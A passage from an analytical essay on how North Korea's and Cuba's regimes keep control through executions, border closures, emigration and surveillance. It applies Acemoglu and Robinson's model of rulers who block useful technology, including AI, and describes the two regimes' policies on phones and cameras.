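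### The succession of 2011

*Keeping Kim*, the Belfer Center's summary of Byman and Lind's paper, names succession as the greatest threat to the regime. Kim Jong-il had spent 14 years as the chosen heir, building support in the army and party. By mid-2010 he had still not publicly named his own heir, and Byman and Lind warned that his sudden death could divide the ruling circle.

In September 2010 Kim Jong-un became a general and a deputy head of the party's military commission. When his father died 15 months later, he took over without visible resistance. In 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed, although Jang had helped to bring him to power, and in 2017 agents killed Kim's half-brother in Malaysia's main airport.

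The warning was sensible given the evidence at the time, but preparations had probably gone further than outsiders could see. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens reports in Persuasion that Kim Jong-un began assembling a friendly elite several years before he took power. He then moved authority from the army back to the party. His father had reportedly faced an attempted coup and assassination plots.

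Kim also frightened the elite directly. *Mapping North Korea’s Executions Before and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) lists 144 executions and death sentences from his first 13 years in power, based on interviews with escapees and reports from five news outlets with sources inside the country. The deadliest year was 2013, with at least 80 people killed. In 28 cases the authorities summoned a chosen audience, mostly at firing ranges and at universities for senior officials in and around Pyongyang. Terrorizing a few thousand insiders this way takes hardly any staff beyond a firing squad.

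### Sealed borders and foreign media

North Korea has never fully reopened the borders it closed in January 2020. Guards had orders to shoot anyone who tried to leave through the north without permission, which made escape nearly impossible, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The number of escapees reaching South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 63 in 2021, and was still only 223 in 2025. Most of these recent arrivals had left North Korea before the closure or had been working abroad.

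The regime also pursues people who have already left. Greitens writes that it dissuades people from leaving, discredits those who go, and deters them from political activity or from contacting relatives. This deterrence can involve threatening phone calls to Seoul, and occasionally murder. A Seoul rights group alleges that the North Korean embassy in Beijing has a secret prison beneath it for people suspected of planning to defect (Kim, 2026, *North Korean embassy in China imprisoning suspected defectors*).

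At home, a law of 2020 allows the death penalty for distributing foreign films and music. Lee and colleagues compared two periods of equal length, each just under five years, before and after the border closed:

| Reported offence | Before: cases (people) | After: cases (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign culture, religion or "superstition" | 4 (7) | 14 (38) |
| Political offences, such as criticising Kim | 4 (4) | 13 (28) |
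| Murder | 9 (10) | 5 (9) |
| All offences | 30 (44) | 65 (153) |

The figures are minimums, and part of the rise could come from better reporting, since two of the five outlets started only in 2023. Few witnesses can confirm the later cases, because only seven of the 880 escapees interviewed left after the closure. But the increase is probably real. The year with the most executions was 2020, before the two new outlets existed, and escapees also told OHCHR that executions had risen since then.

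The crackdown continues. In May 2026 the authorities in Haeju publicly executed two students who had run a secret club for watching South Korean videos, and made student representatives attend, according to the Civicus Monitor's *North Korea: Students executed for watching foreign videos* (2026).

The state has also made people depend on it again for necessities. *Strategies of Political Control under Kim Jong Un* (2023) calls this "coercive distribution" and dates its return to the pandemic. According to OHCHR, the government cut back private trade in grain and medicine and became the main retailer of both. People have more to fear from annoying an official when they buy their rice from a state shop rather than a market trader.

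OHCHR concludes that by the end of the 2010s the government's control over citizens' lives was "the most absolute in decades", and that it tightened further during the pandemic.

### Cuba's lighter methods

The Cuban government kills far fewer of its opponents than North Korea's does. It has executed nobody since 2003, when it shot three men who had hijacked a ferry. It relies more on short detentions, dismissals from work, police surveillance outside homes, and long prison sentences for a minority of dissidents. Rights groups count over a thousand political prisoners in a country of about ten million.

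Cuba's neighbourhood monitoring began in 1960 with the Committees for the Defence of the Revolution. There is one for roughly every block, and most adults belong at least in name. The committees reported on neighbours and also organised vaccinations and blood donations. Many are now barely active because members who spend the morning queuing for bread have little time to monitor their neighbours. Using unpaid informers saves a government money, but it still has to give them some reason to take part.

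Cuba's armed forces have a large stake in the economy through GAESA, a holding company that the defence ministry set up in the 1990s. It controls many of the hotels, the foreign-currency shops, much of the remittance business, and the container port at Mariel. Leaked accounts that the *Miami Herald* published in 2025 put its assets at about $18 billion, mostly in bank deposits. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and the country's comptroller general said in 2024 that her office did not audit the company.

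GAESA gives senior officers a reason to defend the system, because a new government would probably take the company from them. It also gives them a reason to resist any reform that would open its accounts. Running hotels takes many workers, but very few people need to share the profits.

The government faced its hardest test before 2026 on 11 July 2021, when protests over shortages and blackouts started in San Antonio de los Baños, near Havana, and Palma Soriano, in the east. Live video on social media helped spread them to dozens of towns within hours. Díaz-Canel called on revolutionaries to take to the streets, the state cut off mobile internet, and police shot one man dead in Havana. Rights groups counted more than 1,400 arrests.

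In June 2022 Cuban prosecutors reported final judgments against 381 people over the protests. Of these, 297 were sentenced to prison, some for as long as 25 years. In January 2025 the government began to release 553 prisoners, including some of the protesters, after talks with the Vatican. No protest of the same size had followed by then, though emigration may explain this as well as fear.

### Leaving and protesting

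The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike how an organisation or a country is going can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit usually weakens voice, because those most willing to complain are often the first to go.

Cuba's government has deliberately let large numbers of people leave. About 125,000 left through the port of Mariel in 1980. In August 1994, after a riot on the Havana seafront, Fidel Castro told the coast guard to stop holding people back, and some 35,000 set off on rafts. The largest departure came after the 2021 protests. Nicaragua stopped requiring visas for Cubans that November, which opened a land route to the United States. Official figures show that Cuba's population fell 12 percent, from 11.1 million at the end of 2021 to 9.75 million at the end of 2024. The Cuban demographer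 Juan Carlos Albizu-Campos thinks the true population is closer to eight million.

When a critic emigrates, the government faces one fewer protester and often gains a source of remittances. But Cuba also loses electricians, doctors and young workers, and the old people who stay need pensions and care. North Korea keeps its workers by stopping them from leaving, but it has to suppress everyone who wants to leave.

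Exit can also set off protest. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 to explain East Germany, where the loss of dissidents to the West had kept the opposition weak for decades. In 1989 so many people left so publicly through Hungary that everyone else could see how weak the government was. Some of the crowds in Leipzig chanted "We're staying here". Cuba differed largely because Castro controlled when people could leave, whereas East Germans left through a border that Hungary had opened.

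Cuba's government no longer fully controls how much discontent it can relieve through emigration, because the United States has closed most legal routes for Cubans and tightened its southern border since January 2025. More discontented Cubans have to stay on the island, where the fuel crisis is making daily life worse.

Protests in Cuba have increased sharply. *Cuba Witnesses Unprecedented Surge in Street Protests* (Guevara, 2026) reports a record 107 street protests in June, 82 of them in Havana. The previous record was 54, in March. The count comes from the Cuban Observatory of Conflicts, an opposition project, and no neutral body publishes one to compare it with. News agencies saw some of the unrest themselves. CNA's *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity* (2026) describes residents across the city banging pots and shouting "turn on the lights" on 7 July.

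The slogans soon became more political. Diario de Cuba's *'No queremos más comunismo'* (2026) reports shouts against the regime in Havana, Santiago and Cienfuegos on 24 July. It adds that the arrest of a young man in Santiago provoked more anger instead of ending the protest. Pena's *Protests Erupt Across Cuba Amidst Widespread Blackouts* (2026) reports that people in Old Havana shouted "Freedom!" in early August and that police made numerous arrests.

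The Cuban government has responded to protests over blackouts both by arresting people and by restoring power. Fernandez (2026), in *Human Rights Group Cubalex Reports Arrest of Six Individuals Following Anti-Blackout Protest*, describes at least six detentions after a protest in Guantánamo in July. In mid-November, residents of Calabazar, on the edge of Havana, set fire to a bridge after more than a week without power. Salinas (2026), in *Residents of Calabazar, Boyeros Take to Streets After Prolonged Power Outage*, reports that power returned soon afterwards and that party officials and Interior Ministry forces arrived. Navarro (2026), in *Power Outage Sparks Protest Outside Municipal Government in Palma Soriano*, reports that a crowd gathered there on 1 December. Palma Soriano is one of the two towns where the 2021 protests began.

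These protests have mostly stayed within a neighbourhood and ended within hours. A hundred of them spread over a month are easier to contain than fifty in one afternoon, because the same riot police can drive from one to the next. Restoring electricity to a protesting district works only while there is electricity to redirect, and other districts learn that burning something gets results. So far there are no reports of police or soldiers refusing orders. Such refusals would be a much worse sign for the regime than the number of protests.

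### Is control eroding in North Korea?

In the Carnegie Endowment article *The Hollowing Out of Kim Jong Un’s North Korea* (2024), Chung Min Lee argues that the Kim dynasty is breaking down slowly and irreversibly. Lee points to economic decline, weakening belief, the limits of terror and the uncertainty of a fourth succession, for which Kim Jong-un seems to be preparing his young daughter. Lee writes that the security services cannot jail or kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that the fear they inspire is now matched by disgust. Lee still thinks a coup is unlikely and does not predict an early collapse.

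The best evidence for this view concerns foreign media. In a South Korean government survey of 6,300 defectors, 23 percent had watched South Korean dramas or films. Among those who reached the South before 2000, only 8.4 percent had seen any foreign dramas or films. DW's *North Korea ramps up executions over foreign media, says NGO* (2026) quotes an expert who says many children of the elite are "addicted" to smuggled South Korean pop culture.

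Defectors are a poor sample of North Koreans, though. Of the 265 whom Lee and colleagues interviewed about life under Kim Jong-un, about three quarters came from the two provinces along the north-eastern border, where smuggled goods arrive first. In the government survey, 71 percent of defectors said that surveillance had grown stronger under Kim, which gives little sign that the regime is losing its ability to frighten people.

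The word "irreversibly" is the weakest part of Lee's argument. Markets and smuggling loosened the regime's control after the famine, but it has since sealed the border and taken back much of the grain trade. If its control slipped again, it might regain it again. The economy has also grown since Lee wrote, largely thanks to Russia.

Lee could still be right that loyalty is hollow. The economist Timur Kuran pointed out after 1989 that people who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from each other. A hated government can therefore look stable until a small event shows people how many others agree with them. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania called a mass rally to display his support, but the crowd began to jeer, and he was executed four days later. The evidence from North Korea fits both a population that has given up and one that is waiting for a chance. It is much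 clearer that since 2020 the government has become better able to prevent such a chance.

### If citizens could reach capable AI

North Korea keeps information out by denying people internet access, limiting phones to approved software and searching homes. A chatbot on a foreign server would be fairly easy to block, because the user has to send a signal that the police can jam or trace. A model that runs on the user's device would be harder to stop. A model with four billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about two gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte, so it fits on the memory cards that smugglers already use for films.

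Unlike a film, such a model could answer questions about the outside world, diagnose an illness, or help a user remove the controls on a phone. Some North Koreans already have the skills to remove those controls. The Civicus Monitor reports that in August 2026 the authorities ordered inspections at universities nationwide after arresting seven students at Kim Chaek University of Technology who had developed a way round the state's firewall. The regime trains such people for its own computing and cannot easily do without them.

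But a revolt needs people who know that others will join them, and they cannot learn that from a private conversation with an AI model. Cuba's protests of 2021 spread because people saw crowds in other towns on their phones, and the government's first technical response was to cut internet access. A model on a memory card would still work during a shutdown, but people in Santiago could not use it to find out what was happening in Havana. Better-informed citizens would therefore be less of a threat to North Korea's government than citizens who could communicate with each other.

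North Korea could probably keep capable AI away from most of its people for as long as it controls the phones on sale and the border. Cuba has much less chance of doing so, because its people already use the internet and have relatives abroad who can send them phones. Its government would have to tolerate citizens having AI and rely on shutting down the network when crowds gather.

### If the police had it

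AI could take over some of the work of control much more easily than the rest:

| Task | Who does it now in North Korea | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the ruling circle | Rival security agencies | Nearly all the listening, with little equipment |
| Watching ordinary people | Neighbourhood officials and informers | Whatever people do on phones or in front of cameras |
| Searching for banned media | Inspection teams | Checks on phones, but not on hidden memory cards |
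| Stopping a crowd or a mutiny | Police and about 120,000 guard troops | Little, without armed drones or robots |

A poor ruler would gain most from using AI to watch the elite. Recording 5,000 people throughout their 16 waking hours would produce 80,000 hours of audio a day. Listening to it all would take 10,000 people working eight hours each, and every one of them would learn dangerous secrets. A processor that transcribes speech 100 times faster than people talk can handle 2,400 hours of audio a day, so about 35 processors would be enough. A language model could then search the transcripts for signs of a plot, and all the equipment might fit in one room.

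The general population is harder to monitor. Many homes lack reliable electricity, and putting a microphone in every kitchen would cost far more than relying on neighbours to inform. If 2,000 of 20 million adults were plotting, and a system caught 95 percent of them but wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would produce 1,900 correct alarms and about 200,000 false ones. The police could punish everyone flagged, but then loyalty would no longer guarantee safety, and people would have less reason to be loyal. Better software would reduce the false alarms, but until then the state would need more investigators to check them.

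Failing police states have usually had enough information. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers for 16 million people. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but that did not help once the security forces in Leipzig held their fire. AI surveillance could replace many informers, but the ruler would still depend on soldiers. Only machines that can use force themselves would end that dependence, and these are much harder for a poor country to build or buy than software.

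A ruler could get most of AI's protection against coups without delegating decisions to it. Software could flag a suspicious general, for example, and the leader would decide what to do. This makes refusing to delegate easier to sustain than it would be if the ruler had to choose between delegating and not using AI at all. Delegation would become tempting at lower ranks, though, where there would be too many alarms for anyone to review.

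Coup-proofing would have to change, however. It works because no single agency knows everything, but a single AI system monitoring the whole elite would give enormous power to whoever maintained it. A careful ruler would want several systems under rival agencies, and so would still need people in each agency.

Almost all the former senior North Korean officials whom OHCHR interviewed said they could not avoid taking bribes, because their salaries were so low and they had to raise money for their own organisations. Before the pandemic, North Koreans caught with a foreign film could often pay to escape punishment. Software that reported every offence straight to Pyongyang would make control stricter, but it would also deprive arresting officers of their income from bribes. The ruler would then have to pay them properly or risk losing their loyalty.

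## When rulers block a useful technology

A new technology can make a country richer but its ruler easier to remove, which gives the ruler a reason to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this risk to the ruler the political replacement effect, and apply it to new institutions as well as technologies.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block a useful technology when they fear losing power. An older theory held that powerful groups block technology to protect their profits, but Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group sure of keeping power could let the technology in and tax the gains. British landowners did not resist industry, even though it lowered the value of their land, because they expected to go on governing.

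### The ruler's choice

In each period of the model, the ruler decides whether to adopt a technology or reform that costs nothing and raises output. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, and whoever holds power taxes output at a fixed maximum rate. Replacing a ruler costs the country a share of its output, which can be negative if the ruler is bad enough. The share varies unpredictably, but citizens learn it before they decide. A new ruler always adopts the technology, because it brings in more tax at no extra risk.

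Three quantities determine the outcome:

- α (alpha) is output after adoption divided by output before it, so a 5 percent gain means α = 1.05.
- μ (mu) measures how hard the ruler is to replace. It is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has adopted, so at μ = 0.3 the average cost is 30 percent of output.
- γ (gamma) measures how much security adoption destroys. The average cost of replacing a ruler who refuses is γ times μ, so at γ = 2 refusal makes the ruler twice as costly to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that γ is at least 1.

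The actual cost of replacing the ruler is equally likely to be any amount from half of output below its average to half of output above it. If the ruler has adopted the technology, a successor has nothing extra to offer, so citizens keep the ruler unless the cost of replacement is negative. The chance of survival is then 1/2 + μ. If the ruler has refused, a successor would bring a gain of α − 1, so citizens keep the ruler only if replacement costs at least that much. This lowers the chance of survival to 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1).

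A ruler who adopts and survives taxes a larger economy, so survival is worth α times as much. The ruler therefore adopts when

α · P[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P limits a value to between 0 and 1, since no probability can lie outside that range.

### A worked example

For a ruler with μ = 0.3 and γ = 2, replacing the ruler after the technology is adopted costs between −20 and 80 percent of output, so the ruler survives 80 percent of the time. If the ruler blocks the technology, the cost rises to between 10 and 110 percent. A ruler who blocks a 5 percent gain in output is therefore completely safe, because citizens would lose more by replacing the ruler than they would gain from the technology.

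| Gain in output | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 | 1.00 | Block |
| 20% | 1.20 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.90 | Adopt |
| 25% | 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.00 | 0.85 | Adopt |

The ruler switches from refusing to adopting at a gain of about 17 percent. At this μ, the ruler adopts any technology with a gain of 25 percent or more, however large γ is, because refusing is worth at most 1, the value of certain survival at today's income.

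Acemoglu and Robinson also give a shortcut, in which rulers block whenever γ exceeds α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ. It leaves out the upper limit on probabilities, so it can be wrong when γ is large. With μ = 0.3 and γ = 5, the shortcut implies that the ruler blocks a 30 percent gain, but the full condition implies adoption (1.04 against 1).

### Why only rulers in the middle block

A very insecure ruler, with μ = 0, has an even chance of survival after adopting. Refusing a 5 percent gain cuts that chance to 45 percent, so the ruler adopts in order to stay in power. A fully entrenched ruler, with μ of 0.5 or more, is certain to survive adoption and takes the extra revenue. Only rulers between these extremes have security that adoption could destroy. With γ = 2, they block as follows:

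| Gain in output | Rulers who block it |
|---|---|
| 5% | μ between 0.08 and 0.45 |
| 10% | μ between 0.17 and 0.41 |
| 15% | μ between 0.26 and 0.37 |
| 20% | None |

A larger γ widens these ranges, but only up to a limit. Even a ruler with μ close to zero stays in power half the time after adopting a new technology, so one that doubles output is always worth adopting.

North Korea does not fit this result. Market reforms raised Chinese incomes several-fold within a generation, and reforms count as technology in the model. If one period is as long as a reign, no ruler in the basic model would refuse a gain that large, but Kim Jong-il did. The most likely reason is that he did not value output the way the model's ruler does.

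### Rulers who live on rents or want only power

Acemoglu and Robinson extend the model to a ruler who also receives a rent that stays the same whether or not the country adopts the technology. The rent gives him more to lose if he loses office, without increasing what he gains from growth. The ruler in the earlier example faces a 20 percent gain. If he values next period's income at 90 percent of this period's, he adopts the technology when he receives no rents but blocks it once rents make up more than about 55 percent of his income.

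Acemoglu and Robinson do not model a ruler who cares only about staying in power. Such a ruler ignores the larger tax revenue and adopts a technology only if it raises the chance of survival. For μ below 0.5, that requires α to exceed 1 + (γ − 1)μ, or 1.3 in the example. This ruler blocks the 20 percent gain because it would cut the chance of survival from 90 to 80 percent. There is also no longer a gain that every ruler accepts, because the tipping point keeps rising with γ, from 90 percent at γ = 4 to 270 percent at γ = 10.

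As rents grow towards the whole of a greedy ruler's income, the condition for adoption in Acemoglu and Robinson's extension approaches the one for a ruler who wants only power. A greedy ruler with a generous patron may therefore block a technology as stubbornly as a ruler who wants only power.

Patience can also make blocking more likely. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, compares an elite's income from refusing a technology forever with its income from adopting it and perhaps losing power. Suppose the elite receives 10 a year if it refuses and 12 if it adopts, but adoption carries a 30 percent chance of losing power after the first year and receiving only 2 a year from then on. If the elite values each year half as much as the previous one, it adopts the technology, but if it values each year 90 percent as much, it refuses, because it gives more weight to the years it might spend out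 of power. A ruler preparing a child to take over should therefore be especially wary of technologies that threaten the family's hold on power. But such a ruler should also worry more about the slow dangers of falling behind, so patience favours refusal only when adoption is the greater danger.

Acemoglu notes that elites may also adopt a technology in a way that gains them less but lowers their risk of losing power, for example by adding surveillance or giving the new businesses to generals, as in Egypt. If controlled adoption paid the elite in the example 11 a year with a 10 percent risk of losing power, it would be better for the elite than refusal, however patient the elite was.

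### What citizens know and can do

Domestic pressure to adopt comes entirely from the term α − 1, the gain that citizens miss under a ruler who refuses. This assumes that citizens know what a successor could offer and can act on that knowledge. Isolation makes them less likely to know, and repression makes it harder for them to act.

A small change to the model, again not in the paper, shows how much this matters. Let citizens respond to only a fraction *k* of the gain they are missing, so that k = 1 gives the original model and k = 0 describes people who know nothing or can do nothing. With μ = 0.3 and γ = 2, the smallest gain that each kind of ruler adopts is:

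| k | Ruler who lives on taxes | Ruler who wants only power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 300% |
| 0 | 25% | None is large enough |

Isolation and repression have little effect on whether a ruler who lives on taxes blocks a useful technology, since he wants the revenue anyway, but they greatly affect the choice of a ruler who wants only power. With both in place, such a ruler can refuse a technology that would quadruple output and be safer as a result.

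A stagnant autocracy can survive even when its people know that others are richer. North Koreans who know how rich the South is still cannot do anything about it. Cubans know far more than North Koreans about life abroad and run smaller risks when they protest, so *k* is probably higher in Cuba.

### Foreign threats

A foreign enemy can push a ruler to adopt a technology even if citizens cannot. Acemoglu and Robinson add a rival state that may invade and remove the ruler, with invasion less likely the more the country produces. They then multiply each side of the condition by the chance of escaping invasion. If the rival is strong enough to threaten the country even after adoption, the tipping point for the ruler who lives on taxes falls from 17 to 11 percent.

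The effect is larger for a ruler who wants only power. With fully informed citizens, the tipping point falls from 30 to 17 percent. With powerless citizens (k = 0), this ruler would never adopt without an external threat, but with one adopts if the gain is 25 percent or more. An external threat may be the only remaining pressure to adopt for a ruler who has silenced the population and lives on rents.

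A wider gap does not always add to this pressure. Acemoglu and Robinson write that a more developed enemy will typically make blocking less likely, but by their own condition that effect stops once the enemy is strong enough. A 12 percent gain raises the chance of escaping invasion from 50 to 56 percent against a rival twice as strong, and from 3.6 to 4.0 percent against one 28 times as strong. Both chances rise by the same proportion, so the ruler has the same incentive in each case. This exact result depends on how the model treats luck in war, but more generally, a ruler who is hopelessly behind gains little safety from catching up slightly.

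Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between a country's output and its risk of invasion. They can deter a much richer enemy, so a ruler who has them can let the country lag in other fields.

### The nineteenth-century cases

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some countries industrialised before others. The 2006 article covers five countries, and an earlier working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), discusses the United States in more detail. The figures are estimates of industrial output per head by the historian Paul Bairoch, with Britain in 1900 set at 100:

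| Country | Explanation in the model | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong political competition | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Britain | Entrenched elite with modest rents | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | Elite entrenched from the 1850s | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Japan | Foreign threat from 1853 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| Austria-Hungary | Insecure elite with large rents | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | Insecure elite with large rents | 6 | 8 | 20 |

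The best evidence is what rulers and officials said at the time. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Friedrich von Gentz, an adviser to the Austrian government, said it did not want the masses to become well-off and independent, and asked, "How could we otherwise rule over them?" In Russia, Nicholas I held back industry and railways until his death in 1855. Defeat in the Crimean War persuaded his successor, Alexander II, to build railways and free the serfs. Industrial growth then created the urban unrest that his predecessors had feared, culminating in the revolution of 1905.

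Japan shows how a ruling group can adopt a useful technology and stay in control. After American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders concluded that weakness would be fatal. The government that took over in 1868 stripped the great lords of their powers and left much of industry to a few families with close ties to the state.

The cases are better evidence that rulers block technology for fear of losing power than that rulers with a middling hold on power are the most likely to block it. Nobody measured how secure these elites were, and an elite that survived is easily called entrenched in hindsight. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in the working paper that Germany went through the revolutions of 1848 as intensely as Austria-Hungary did. They also describe the Austrian and Russian governments as promoting industry by the 1860s, yet Germany pulled furthest ahead of both countries after that.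 Blocking can explain why the two countries started late, but something else must have slowed them once it ended. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative and say that proper statistical tests are still needed.

### If AI makes the ruler safer

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest three reasons why a new technology might weaken a ruler, and AI could reverse each of them.

One reason rulers block a useful technology is that it enriches their rivals, as factories enriched the middle class. AI would also enrich rivals if private firms owned it. If the state owned the data centres and needed few workers to run them, most of the new wealth would go to the ruler.

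Change can also make it harder to tell where the next revolt will start. Suppose a ruler has 12 battalions and knows that three of ten regions are dangerous, so each of the three gets four. If a new industry means that trouble could start in any of the ten, the ruler has to station about one battalion in each. AI surveillance could again show the ruler where to concentrate troops.

Finally, a ruler who has survived for years is probably good at handling present conditions and may be worse at new ones. A leader skilled at setting generals against each other might have no talent for supervising AI. But if AI took over the generals' work, that leader would have fewer generals to manage.

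If AI makes refusal the riskier choice, γ falls below 1, which the original model does not allow. With μ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the ruler adopts every technology that raises output. He also adopts one that cuts output by 5 percent, because he values the extra security more than the lost revenue, but he refuses one that cuts it by 10 percent. A ruler who wants only power accepts output losses of up to 15 percent. *Technology adoption in autocratic economies* also finds that autocrats can adopt too much technology when adoption is costly for society.

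The best evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of local unrest with police purchases of facial-recognition systems, and found that police bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the systems worked, they used weather that tends to bring people out to protest, which police cannot control. Such weather led to less unrest in places where police already had more AI. AI bought by other public bodies had no such effect, so the result does not simply reflect richer or more modern local governments. Police forces that bought more AI also hired fewer officers afterwards.

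These results concern protests rather than coups, and they come from China, which has capable police and a large AI industry. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Poorer countries that buy the technology may get different results. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) studies equipment from the Chinese company Huawei around the world and finds that the equipment's effect on surveillance and repression depends on a country's existing political institutions.

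AI also has too many different uses for a single γ to describe. Cameras that identify protesters probably make a ruler safer, while AI assistants that citizens can use freely might do the opposite. Giving AI command of the army could make a ruler much safer or, if Harari is right about the danger, much easier to remove. The model therefore predicts that rulers will adopt the uses that protect them and block the rest unless the gain is very large.

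### North Korea and Cuba in the model

The long survival of North Korea's rulers shows only how safe they are while the country stays closed. In the model's terms, it is evidence of a high γμ (security after refusal) but not much evidence about μ (security after adoption), so the model does not predict adoption just because they look entrenched. A regime that has never opened up cannot know how well it would survive doing so. Kim Jong-un is probably in the model's middle range, very secure as things are but unsure of surviving a flow of information or private wealth. He also receives rents, rules people who can do little to remove him, and has nuclear weapons to deter invasion. All of this gives him reason to block new technologies, except those that make him safer.

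Cuba's rulers are less secure. They allowed dollars and self-employment when Soviet aid ended, then restricted both after Venezuelan oil arrived. The model predicts this pattern when rents fall and then recover, though a simpler explanation is that the government reformed when it ran out of money. The present fuel crisis has cut rents again and probably lowered μ, which should make the leadership more willing to adopt useful technologies and reforms. The 176 economic measures of June fit that prediction. The leadership's refusal to discuss political change also fits the model, because competitive elections would have a very high γ.

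Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction about education fits Cuba and North Korea less well. They expect less blocking where workers are well educated, because educated workers gain more from new technology. Cuba ranks far higher in schooling than in income, and North Korea educates nearly all its children, yet both governments have blocked reforms for decades. Political control over what schools teach may explain part of this, since in their model education can also help people organise against a ruler.

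Kim Jong-un and Miguel Díaz-Canel took over the party, the police and the officials along with the office, so they had the same reasons to block technology as their predecessors. North Korea and Cuba therefore don't fit the basic model's assumption that every new ruler adopts blocked technology. Under that assumption, the technology arrives whenever a ruler falls, but a change of leader need not bring it if the successor comes from inside the regime.

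The model also assumes that citizens remove rulers, although autocrats have more to fear from insiders. Acemoglu and Robinson say that coups would give similar results, but that depends on how much insiders lose when the ruler blocks a technology. Officers who already have imported cars and foreign currency would gain less from a reforming successor than farmers would. They might still remove the ruler if they believed that foreign AI had made their army useless, or that AI at home was about to replace them.

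Adoption is free in the model, but AI needs chips, electricity and engineers. A poor government could therefore go without AI because it cannot afford it, and outsiders might mistake this for a political decision. In the model, the ruler's proportional gain from the technology is also the same in every period, while the gain from AI may keep growing. A ruler who lives on taxes would allow AI once the gain passed the tipping point. No gain would be large enough to persuade a ruler who wants only power, faces no serious foreign threat and rules people who cannot act.

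## What North Korea and Cuba have adopted and refused

North Korea and Cuba have both adopted some new technology, although the case for refusal treats them as regimes that keep it out. North Korea has millions of mobile phones and has studied AI since the 1990s. Cuba has had a national AI strategy since 2024. Both governments mainly refuse technology that would let citizens communicate outside the state's control.

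| Technology | Likely effect on the ruler's security | What the regime does |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and fingerprint records, North Korea | Raises it | Adopts them as far as electricity allows |
| Drones and military AI, North Korea | Raises it against foreign enemies | Adopts them, mostly at an early stage |
| Cybercrime and remote IT work, North Korea | Raises it by bringing in foreign money | Runs both under supervision |
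| Phones and a national intranet, North Korea | Could go either way | Allows them with heavy controls |
| Mobile internet, Cuba | Could go either way | Allowed it late, at high prices, and cuts it off in a crisis |
| Open internet, North Korea | Lowers it | Refuses it |
| Independent networks and satellite internet, Cuba | Lowers it | Refuses them |

The middle column is a matter of judgement, and anything a regime adopts can look safe in hindsight. North Korea's treatment of mobile phones is a better test, because the regime banned them and later allowed them again.

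### Phones without the internet

North Korea opened a mobile network in 2002 and banned phones in 2004, soon after an explosion wrecked the railway station at Ryongchon. Kim Jong-il's train had passed through hours earlier, and there were rumours that someone had used a phone to set off the explosion. In late 2008 the regime launched a new network with the Egyptian company Orascom. According to NTI, a US nonprofit, this network has separate channels for locals, foreigners and special users, to control what each can reach.

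38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) estimates that North Korea has 6 to 7 million mobile phone lines, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* puts the number at 7.85 million. That is about one line for every three or four people. Mobile coverage reaches 94 percent of the population. People can make video calls, shop and pay by phone, but they cannot call abroad. Mobile data connects only to a national intranet of approved sites, and more than 99 percent of North Koreans are not on the internet.

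Chinese factories make North Korea's smartphones, and North Korean brands install a modified version of Android on them, according to 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea's Cellular Sector* (2026). The phones reject any app or file without the government's digital signature. An app called Trace Viewer takes screenshots that users cannot open or delete. Fortune (2025) reports that on a phone the BBC examined, the app took a screenshot every five minutes, and the phone's software changed the Korean word for "South Korea" to "puppet state" as the user typed.

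People could not check all these screenshots. If 7 million people each used a phone for four hours a day, the phones would take about 336 million screenshots daily. An inspector who spent two seconds on each could check 14,400 in a shift, so the state would need more than 23,000 inspectors. For now the screenshots probably work mainly by frightening people and by giving police something to check when they stop someone in the street, but software that recognises forbidden images could examine all of them.

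Phones like these may make the regime safer than a ban would. A North Korean can adjust a radio to receive foreign stations, but bypassing a phone's controls is much harder. People who get grain vouchers and medicine through an app also leave a record of what they receive.

North Korea has refused only the open internet, and it has done so by choice. Cables connect the country to the internet through China and Russia, and some universities and offices in Pyongyang have monitored access. The restriction makes AI research harder. In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a programmer who defected listed internet access, international exchange and hardware among the main obstacles.

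### Cameras that watch the police

*Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (Williams and Slavney, 2024) draws on interviews with 40 escapees, a survey of 100 people still living in the country, and state media and scientific journals. In state media coverage, most classrooms in the big cities have cameras, and head teachers can zoom in on one pupil or teacher. State media tend to show model schools, so classroom cameras are probably less common in the country as a whole. Cameras appeared at junctions in Pyongyang around 2016, and have appeared on roads in and out of the city since 2021. Anyone renewing an identity card has to give fingerprints and a photograph, so the state has what it needs for a biometric database of the whole population.

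Some estimates suggest that as many as 1 in 20 North Koreans, or 1.3 million people, are part of the surveillance system. Williams and Slavney expect cameras to add to this network of people rather than replace it. A neighbour can notice that someone's lights go off at a different time or that a house has more visitors than usual. Informers also don't need electricity, and escapees from rural areas described going months without it.

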